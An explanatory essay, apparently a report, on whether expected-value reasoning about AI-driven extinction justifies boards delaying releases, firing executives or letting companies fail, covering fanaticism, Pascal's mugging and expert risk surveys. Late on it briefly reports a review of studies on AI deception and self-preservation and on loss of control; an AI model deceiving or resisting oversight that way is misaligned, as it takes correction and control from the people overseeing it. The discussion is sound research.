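# Expected-Value Reasoning About Existential Risk as a Basis for Institutional Action

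## What is the expected-value argument for unusual action by a board?

In expected-value reasoning about existential risk, a decision-maker multiplies the chance that an action will avert a civilisation-ending catastrophe by the harm the catastrophe would do, then compares the result with the action's drawbacks. Safety regulators make similar calculations about road accidents and pollution. Philosophers and economists have applied the method to human extinction since the early 2000s. More recently it has become a practical matter, because some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have directors whose job includes thinking about catastrophe. These directors may believe that their votes could slightly change humanity's chance of survival. If they are right, the calculation can favour almost anything a board could do to its own company.

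The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that has a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $10, although $10 is not a possible payout. The usual decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct prematurely, or will permanently and drastically lose its potential for desirable development. Lost potential is harder to recognise than extinction. Greaves (2023) finds the notion unclear and surveys rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. It is still an open question whether a catastrophe must destroy potential or only expected value. The calculations below avoid this problem by counting only extinction.

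The last definition matters most for a board. The difference made by an action is the amount by which it changes the probability of catastrophe. Write p₀ for that probability if the board does nothing and p₁ if it acts, N for the number of people who would die, v for the value of preventing one death, and C for the cost of acting. Then

net expected benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × N × v − C

The formula uses only the difference between p₀ and p₁. A director may be right that the total risk is 5%, but halting a product may do nothing to reduce that risk if a rival launches the same thing a month later. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses a model with separate terms for the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. When the risk is low and spending is ineffective, optimal spending in the model can be zero.

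### Boards and their unusual powers

A board of directors is the small group at the top of a corporation. Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, where, under the *General Corporation Law*, the board manages or directs a company's business and affairs. In practice, executives run the company and the board supervises them. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles of corporate governance, says a board's usual functions include guiding strategy, reviewing risk policies, overseeing major spending and replacing key executives when necessary.

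None of this requires a view on human extinction, but Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has explained why it wanted directors who would have one. Stockholders ordinarily elect directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have strong reason to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic considers this a poor arrangement when a company does great harm to people who have no contract with it (economists call such effects externalities), and it expects AI to create externalities of unprecedented size, up to "fundamental threats to humanity". It therefore set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic says it created the Trust because extreme events are possible, and does not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. Directors appointed by the Trust now hold a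 majority of the board.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, arrived at a similar arrangement in a different way. It began as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that directors of its new for-profit arm would consider only that mission, and not stockholders' profits, on questions of safety and security (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

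Directors of this kind have a range of unusual actions open to them, meaning steps within or at the edge of their formal powers that they would not take in ordinary business. The steps form a rough ladder, from the cheap and reversible to the ruinous:

- Demanding information. This is the mildest step, but it has effects. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee's requests for more data had often held up a model. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony.
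- Delaying a release. OpenAI (2025) describes the committee as having authority to hold back a release until it is satisfied about safety. Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay. The reasons are not public, and they need not have involved extinction: in an interview that Fortune (2025) carried, he described a much wider remit, and the committee could equally halt a chatbot that damaged users' mental health.
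- Overriding management. The same committee can impose safeguards, or stop a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would let it proceed.
- Dismissing the chief executive. The power is an ordinary one. What makes its use unusual is the reason, for instance a belief that this person's leadership raises the chance of catastrophe.
- Merging with a rival or yielding to it. OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this sort: to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first.
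- Letting the organisation fail, whether by refusing investment or by keeping a halt in place until the money runs out.
- Breaking a rule or a law. This step goes past the edge of a board's powers. According to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, a director cannot make a corporation violate the law for profit; what directors may lawfully do for other motives is a matter of their legal duties.

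### A six-month delay

Suppose a company is about to launch a product. The board can delay the launch for six months at a cost of $10 billion, counting the losses of everyone affected, including users. Its advisers estimate that the delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Assume for now that this estimate is correct, although whether anyone could know such a number is a serious problem.

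Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by a million). This figure is an average over two possible outcomes. The delay has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, but almost certainly it saves nobody and the $10 billion buys nothing.

To compare lives with dollars, the board can use the value of a statistical life, a figure governments already use. Researchers derive it from what people pay, or say they would pay, for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023. At a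 slightly cautious $13 million, 8,000 expected lives are worth $104 billion, more than ten times the cost of the delay. The current official figure would give about $114 billion. At $13 million per life, the delay would break even if it reduced the risk by about one in ten million.

The calculation looks less unusual when done per person. At this valuation, cutting a person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $13 to them, and the delay costs $1.25 per person alive.

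The argument also holds under considerably less favorable assumptions. The American figure for the value of a life is too high for most of the world, but halving it still leaves an expected benefit of $52 billion. The product's own benefits are a harder problem. If it would speed up medical research, for example, a six-month delay could lead to deaths, and about 7,200 deaths beyond the losses already covered by the $10 billion would cancel the entire gain. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

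The same assumptions also give the break-even point for other steps on the ladder. The costs in this table are invented for illustration.

| Action | Assumed cost | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding one more safety report | $1 million | about 1 in 100 billion |
| Delaying the product for six months | $10 billion | about 1 in 10 million |
| Letting a company worth $500 billion fail | $500 billion | about 1 in 200,000 |

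The last row explains most of the argument's force and the alarm about it. By this arithmetic, directors who believed that their company's collapse would make humanity safer by one part in 200,000 would have a reason to let it collapse. The decision depends on the difference between one in 200,000 and one in 20 million, which few people have any feeling for.

### The premises

Written out, the argument for an unusual action has five premises.

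1. Stakes: human extinction would be at least as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, with each death valued as institutions value other deaths.
2. Probability: there is a real chance of extinction from a source that the board's decisions could affect.
3. Difference made: the proposed action would lower that chance, once rivals, staff and governments have reacted, by more than the break-even amount.
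4. Authority: the board has the power to take the action, and its duties permit it.
5. No better option: nothing else the board could do would achieve more for the same cost, or as much for less.

Therefore the board should take the action.

The argument also assumes that the board should choose the action with the highest expected value, a rule someone could reject while accepting all five premises. Premise 2 limits how much risk an action could remove, but a large existing risk is not evidence that a particular vote would reduce it. The argument depends most on premise 3, which can be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. For example, a delay that hands the market to a more reckless competitor makes p₁ larger than p₀. Premise 4 is a different kind of premise, because the first three could all be true of an action that the board has no right to take.

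### The case from consistency

The best reason to take the argument seriously is that institutions already reason this way. Transport and environmental regulators impose costs on whole industries to remove small risks of death, and this is considered normal. An institution that will pay $13 million to prevent one expected death on the roads, but nothing to prevent 8,000 expected deaths from extinction, needs to explain the difference. It cannot do so by saying that extinction is improbable, because the figure of 8,000 already accounts for the probability.

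Jones applies the argument to a whole society. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified by the benefit to people already alive.

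In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley estimate the costs and benefits to the US of a decade-long government package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They put its cost below $400 billion and judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even if each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discounted at a steep 7% a year over ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. The weak point is the 0.1-point estimate, which they support with a plausibility argument rather than a measurement.

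Unlike a government, which spends its citizens' money on their own safety, a board spends mostly other people's money on the safety of strangers. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* brings companies closer to governments by recommending that they use the value of a statistical life when they decide about risks from their products. It gives General Motors' faulty ignition switches as a cautionary example, typical of firms that fail to weigh cost against risk systematically. If the delayed product is itself the source of the danger, the directors are in the position of a carmaker with a suspect part, and strangers have a much stronger claim on them than they would on a board that chose to fund asteroid defence.

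The best evidence against the appeal to consistency comes from US spending on asteroid deflection. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, points out that official values of a life come from settings where some people die and the rest live on. Applying them to extinction assumes that the loss of everyone equals the sum of individual losses, and governments do not act as if that were true. From the asteroid spending, she estimates an implied value of about $0.75 million per American life. At that value, the six-month delay is worth only $6 billion and fails the test.

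Her estimate rests on rough guesses, including that the spending halved the risk, and there is more than one possible explanation for low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, which would count against premise 1. Or they may misjudge small probabilities and expect other countries to pay. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence, which fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is correct, spending is low because of neglect, and we can't infer from it what a life is worth.

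The consistency argument counts more heavily against premise 5. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $400 million or less for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk, while the delay would cost $10 billion, at least 25 times as much, for the same reduction. The comparison is loose, because their figure covers catastrophes short of extinction and a company cannot buy a government programme. Still, a board that accepts official life values because regulators use them also has to compare the costs of alternatives, as regulators do. Even if the delay's benefits were ten times its cost, it could still be a poor way to spend $10 billion on human survival.

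## Do enormous stakes justify acting on tiny probabilities?

The six-month delay passed a test that counted only the 8 billion people now alive. Many writers on existential risk think this leaves out most of the loss, because extinction would also prevent every generation that might have followed. In 2013 Bostrom put the loss at more than 10¹⁶ human lives, assuming that a billion people are alive at any time, each living for about a century, over the billion years that Earth might stay habitable. He considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out the settlement of other planets and any minds that run on computers. Including them raised his estimate to 10⁵² lives.

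With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, cutting extinction risk by one in a million saves 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. At $13 million per life, that is worth $130 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. The delay then breaks even if it cuts the risk by about one in 13 trillion, compared with about one in 10 million if only present lives count.

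At that level the evidence hardly matters. The advisers' estimate could be ten million times too high and the delay would still pass. If the directors see only one chance in a million that the advisers are right, and think the delay otherwise does nothing, the expected reduction is still one in a trillion, thirteen times what would justify the delay. Tarsney (2026) points out in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that doubt about the size of the future doesn't weaken the case for the delay either. If the best guess is 10¹⁶ lives but 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ are equally likely, their average is about 5 × 10¹⁶, so the uncertainty raises the stakes fivefold.

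The direction of the effect still matters enormously. If the delay would on balance raise the risk by one in a trillion, the same arithmetic gives an equally strong reason to reject it. The board would have to know which of two minute effects is larger, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could settle that.

A director who refused to count future people would still face the underlying problem. The calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death, and some moral views deny this. But Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, observes that most rival views, including those based on average welfare or only on the welfare of people who will exist anyway, also put no limit on how good an outcome can be. On those views, the enormous payoff might be a very long life instead of a very large population.

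### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism, in decision theory, is a precise claim about gambles:

For any probability ε > 0 and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a gamble yielding V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

If value has no upper limit, expected-value reasoning implies that large enough stakes justify acting on even a tiny probability. A probability ε of gaining V has a higher expected value than a certain gain of v whenever V is greater than v/ε. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the subject, illustrates this with two outcomes called *Utopia* and *Mega Utopia*. However good Utopia is, a fanatic would give it up for a minute chance of Mega Utopia, provided Mega Utopia is sufficiently better.

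Pascal's mugging shows how strange it is to act on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the case to Bostrom and to informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If you think there is one chance in a thousand trillion that this is true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, so paying is a good deal. If you are more sceptical, the stranger can promise more. In a boardroom, the mugger could be a consultant or an employee with a story of catastrophe that nobody can quite rule out. They could make up for a weak story by describing a bigger catastrophe.

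A familiar defence of maximising expected value is that it works out best in the long run. This is roughly true for a transport regulator, which makes many decisions about separate small risks, so the number of lives it saves should be close to the number it expected. Kosonen gives a counterexample in which Satan offers Pascal a toss of a coin heavily biased towards tails. Heads creates an astronomical number of happy planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. Satan returns with the same offer every fifty years, and even after 20 million tosses the chance of a single head is negligible. Accepting maximises expected value each time but is almost certain to be the worse policy overall. A board deciding about extinction is more like Pascal than like the regulator, because it won't get thousands of attempts.

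The other common defence derives the rule from axioms of rational preference, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). People who satisfy the axioms behave as if they were maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome counts in their decisions. But the standard axioms require utility to be bounded, as Kosonen notes, so they do not support fanaticism.

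### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

A board cannot dismiss fanaticism as a curiosity, because the alternatives are also strange. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story about a deathbed. You hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

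There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept the whole series, which makes a theory reckless (recklessness is nearly the same thing as fanaticism). The second is to hold that at some point a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the prize, which makes a theory timid. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas find all three unpalatable and do not choose between them. Wilkinson uses an argument with the same structure, the continuum argument, to defend fanaticism, but admits that it won't persuade everyone, because someone could deny that a bigger prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability.

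He answers the complaint that fanaticism is absurd by questioning the intuition behind it. People judge small probabilities poorly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. This weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism but gives no positive reason to be a fanatic.

Wilkinson's Egyptology objection goes further. Suppose you prefer saving one life for certain to a long shot at some vast payoff, and the total value of everything that happened in ancient Egypt, which you cannot affect, is added to both options. If you know that value, it should make no difference. But if you are sufficiently uncertain about it, and extreme values are not too improbable, the long shot becomes better by stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least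 as high a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a higher chance for some level. Almost every decision theorist accepts that a dominant option is better. Your choice today would therefore depend on how much you know about ancient Egypt. You could even know in advance that studying Egypt would make you prefer the safe option whatever you found, and still have to prefer the long shot until you had studied it. Wilkinson thinks accepting fanaticism is less absurd than accepting these consequences.

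However, distant facts may sometimes be relevant. Tarsney imagines that humanity must flee Earth and can build only one of two ships. The ships are equally likely to work, but the first works only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and the second only if humanity is alone. It seems reasonable to prefer the second ship, since it guards against a universe with no intelligent life left, and this reason depends on whether there are civilisations that nobody will ever meet.

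Fanatics have a consistency problem of their own. In lotteries modelled on the St Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands tails, and the prize improves with each flip. If it improves steeply enough, a fanatic must prefer a ticket to every prize it could win. Once she learns what her ticket has won, she will therefore swap the prize for a fresh ticket, even one whose prizes are all slightly worse. She can foresee this but cannot avoid it without changing her preferences or binding herself in advance. Tarsney considers this a strong argument against fanaticism. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* makes the related point that some arguments against ignoring the mugger work only against the less plausible versions of that view, and the rest also cause problems for fanatics.

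### Capping value or ignoring small chances

The most conventional way to avoid fanaticism is to cap utility, so that each further improvement in an outcome counts for less and the total never passes some limit. In a crude version, the board treats no future as worth more than 100 times the present population, or 800 billion lives. The delay is then justified only if it cuts the risk by at least about one in a billion. That threshold is very small, but evidence could still show that the delay falls short of it.

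Nothing in a bounded theory determines where the ceiling on value should be, and a high enough ceiling changes nothing in practice. Bounded theories also face more serious objections. Kosonen shows that, combined with the view that the value of lives adds up, they will sometimes recommend an option that is better for no one and worse for some. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if the universe already contains enough good elsewhere, a bounded theory implies that relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people is nearly worthless. They are especially doubtful about a limit on how bad things can get, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

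A ceiling on utility can even strengthen the case for a long shot, as Tarsney (2023) explains in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Suppose extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be splendid. Saving a life today then adds hardly any utility, because it almost certainly improves a world already close to the ceiling. A tiny cut in extinction risk may count for more, because it offers a small chance of replacing a far worse outcome with one near the ceiling.

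The older proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. In its simple form, its results depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who ignored each of them would see no value in the offer.

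A repaired version, tail discounting, ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to some total probability, say 0.01%, except to break ties. It doesn't depend on how one divides up the outcomes. But it violates one of the standard axioms, and Kosonen shows that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to "money pumps", sequences of individually attractive trades that leave them with a sure loss.

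### A small risk and a small difference

Suppose the total risk of extinction this century is 5%, and the delay would lower it to 4.9999%. Nobody needs to be a fanatic to worry about a 5% risk, which is the chance of rolling a one on a twenty-sided die. The tiny probability is the one-in-a-million reduction from the delay. Some people confuse the two and dismiss the whole subject as Pascal's mugging, while others make the same mistake when they justify a particular vote by citing the 5%.

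Tarsney argues that real decisions about existential risk nearly always involve a small change to a substantial probability, much like voting in a close election. In such cases, the advice to ignore small chances is ambiguous. Suppose a delay would lower a 5% risk of extinction by one in a million. Tail discounting removes the worst 0.01% of outcomes from each option, but extinction still occupies the next 4.99%, so the delay counts almost exactly as much as before. A rule that ignores unlikely circumstances would instead drop the one-in-a-million case in which the delay saves everyone, and so would assign the delay no benefit.

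Tarsney proves that the second rule, always preferring a certain gain to a sufficiently small shift in probability, leads to preferences that run in a circle. His proof amounts to a game played on a wheel with a million equally likely slots. A dealer offers to add one unit of value to every slot in exchange for removing 1,000,001 units from slot 1. Under the rule, the player accepts, because the gain is certain and the chance of landing on slot 1 is tiny. The dealer then makes the same offer for slot 2, and then for each remaining slot. After a million deals, every slot has gained 1,000,000 units and lost 1,000,001, so the player is one unit worse off wherever the wheel stops.

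If ten thousand corporate decisions each add one in a million to the risk of extinction, and every board dismisses its own contribution as negligible, together they raise the risk by about one percentage point. This seems to me the best reason for boards to consider even a one-in-a-million difference.

### Uncertainty about everything else

Tarsney concludes that rationality allows a range of attitudes to long shots and rules out only the extremes. He then argues that the choice of attitude matters less in practice than one would expect. He uses the same mathematics as the Egyptology objection, but treats the result as a finding about real decisions.

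The total value of the world includes everything a decision cannot affect, such as the lives of all past people and animals, and nobody knows this total to within billions of lives. A certain gain of 769 lives, which is what $10 billion buys at $13 million each, therefore barely changes the chance that the total will reach any given level. The change is at most about 769 divided by the spread of the uncertainty. A long shot with a vast payoff changes that chance by roughly its own probability of success. If this probability is greater than that ratio, the long shot stochastically dominates the certain gain, and anyone who accepts stochastic dominance has to prefer it.

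If the spread (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) is 10 billion lives, the threshold for the delay is about one in 13 million, so a one-in-a-million delay passes but a one-in-a-trillion delay does not. Below the threshold, the size of the payoff makes no difference to the argument, so Tarsney avoids the most extreme demands. For instance, you may still go to restaurants even though there is a tiny chance that you are carrying a new pathogen that could end humanity.

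To accept the argument, a director must make the strong assumptions that value adds up across all times and species and that extreme totals are not too improbable. Counting animals widens the spread and lowers the threshold, perhaps by a great deal. The argument also requires a payoff far larger than the spread, so it cannot work with present lives alone.

### Thorstad's objection and the time of perils

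In the blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that figures such as Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives overlook later dangers. Surviving this century does not secure the next billion years, because humanity would also have to survive every century after it.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the risk of extinction in each century, the same for ever. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

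v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Now remove this century's risk entirely. Each term loses one factor of (1 − r), so the sum becomes v/r, and the gain is

v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v

Eliminating this century's risk gains one century's worth of value, whatever the size of the risk. If r is 10%, the value of the future rises from 9v to 10v; if r is 1%, it rises from 99v to 100v. Removing a larger risk raises the chance of survival more, but this is exactly offset because, in this model, a larger risk also recurs in every later century and shortens the expected future.

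Removing a fraction of this century's risk gains the same fraction of v, the value of one century. If the risk per century, r, is 5% and a century contains 10 billion lives, a delay that lowers the risk by one in a million is worth 200,000 lives in expectation. This is 25 times the figure for present lives, but 50,000 times smaller than the figure from Bostrom's estimate. The delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by about one in 260 million.

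This model yields 10¹⁶ lives only if the risk is about one in a million per century. Anyone who accepts the 10¹⁶ figure and thinks the present risk is several per cent must therefore believe that the risk will later fall enormously, which is the "time of perils" hypothesis. If the risk is r this century and a much lower s in every later century, removing the present risk gains vr/s. With r at 5% and s at one in a million, that is 50,000 centuries' worth of value. The gain is this large only if the danger passes soon. If the 5% risk lasts for ten centuries, the gain falls by more than a third, and if it lasts for a hundred, by over 99%.

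Defenders of the hypothesis expect mature technology, wiser institutions and settlements on other planets to make humanity safer. Tarsney calls the hypothesis speculative, but thinks it would be overconfident to give it a probability below, say, 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a future of 10¹⁶ lives makes the delay worth about 10 million lives in expectation. Much smaller probabilities can also produce huge expected values. One chance in a billion billion of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives is worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation.

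This is a good reply for someone who already accepts fanaticism, and Tarsney acknowledges that it depends on fanaticism. For anyone else, the time of perils has to be a serious possibility, and the case for that rests on general arguments rather than observation. Thorstad's model rests on the opposite guess, that risk stays constant forever. But it shows that the astronomical figures come from an assumption about later centuries, which no fact about a company's product can confirm.

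### What a board needs to believe

The table gives the smallest cut in extinction risk that would justify each of two actions on the ladder, assuming the same invented costs as before and a value of $13 million per life.

| Lives counted | Six-month delay ($10 billion) | Letting the company fail ($500 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Future with a constant 5% risk per century | 1 in 260 million | 1 in 5 million |
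| Future capped at 100 times the present population | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 million |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives | 1 in 13 trillion | 1 in 260 billion |

If directors have good grounds to think that the delay would cut the risk by one in a million, they can justify it as an ordinary safety expense, without counting future people or accepting fanaticism. The same reasoning supports demanding information, which takes so little effort that almost any real effect would justify it, and letting the company fail if this would cut the risk by one in 10,000.

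Counting only present lives does not justify letting the company fail for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, but counting future lives on a modest estimate does. The decision therefore depends on whether the directors should count people who do not yet exist. Ethicists dispute this, and a director can answer yes without being a fanatic. If the reduction is one in a billion, only the last row supports letting the company fail. Someone who votes for it on that basis must assume an astronomically large future and be willing to accept near-certain losses for a minute chance of securing it.

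The delay looks weaker when compared with ordinary charity. Tarsney cites an estimate by GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that the best health programmes save a life for about $3,500. At that rate $10 billion would save nearly 3 million people, though the cost per life would surely rise long before anyone had spent that much. Few companies face a choice between the delay and health programmes, but a charitable foundation might. It would need to count future generations to prefer the delay, which saves only 8,000 expected lives.

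Directors can find out which argument they are relying on by changing the estimate. If the advisers revise the delay's effect from one in a million to one in a billion, the expected benefit to people alive today drops from 8,000 lives to eight, and the argument from present lives fails. A director whose vote stays the same was relying on the number of people who might live in the future.

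## Can estimates of catastrophe be trusted enough to act on?

So far this report has assumed that the delay cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million. A real board would have to get that number from someone. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are easy to find, but nearly all of them come from asking people for their opinion, since there are no past cases to count.

### Who produces the numbers

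*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In 2023, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of the researchers contacted, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A second group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from humanity's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Chance could explain the mismatch, since different people answered the two questions, but the 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

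Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put more effort into each answer. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people spent June to October writing forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. Some were experts on particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. This gives people a reason to think hard, but a forecaster could win by knowing more about the other participants than about the risk.

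The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than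 $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years.

Some of the people who build AI systems have also given estimates. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. These people know things about unreleased models that survey respondents don't. But each estimate is one person's judgement, given without a calculation that a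 board could check.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Extinction or equally severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
| Hadshar, superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Hadshar, AI experts | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Hubinger, in Rosenbacke and colleagues | AI kills all humans | A decade | Above 10% |
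| Amodei, in Scher and colleagues | Civilisation-scale catastrophe | None given | 10–25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or similar | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

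One of the largest numbers in the table, 21.5%, is the estimate for the smallest catastrophe, which is a million deaths (one eight-thousandth of humanity) or a $100 billion loss that need not kill anyone. A director who put 21.5% into the formula as the chance of extinction would be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

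### How far the numbers disagree

Even with the same definition, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to work through their differences. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

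Estimates vary partly because of who answers. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate, on a question adapted from Grace and colleagues, fell in the 40–60% range (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. Among experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled machine-learning researchers had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety.

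Wording also has large effects on estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median arrival date for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years between two descriptions of it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from about 5% to about one in 15 million after they saw example odds for other rare events. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown that it is small.

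The 2022 tournament's results do not show whether to believe superforecasters or experts about extinction risk by 2100, because accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with views about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The two groups did about equally well overall, and as individuals neither group beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This counts against any low estimate of risk that depended on slow AI progress.

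The sceptics' case rested only partly on slow timelines. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Many of the superforecasters' arguments were about how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in very remote places, and those arguments do not depend on when the technology arrives.

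Direct evidence about AI systems can't yet replace opinion. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies of behaviour such as deception and self-preservation in AI systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which they said was a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The main weakness of the evidence was that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. They add that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without acting irresponsibly.

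Premise 2 of the argument, which requires a real chance of extinction, does not depend on resolving this disagreement. Even if a board doubted every higher estimate in the table, the superforecasters' 0.38% would still imply about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is enough to worry about.

### The number nobody has estimated

The board gets stuck on Premise 3 because it needs to know what difference its own decision would make, and almost none of these studies covered that.

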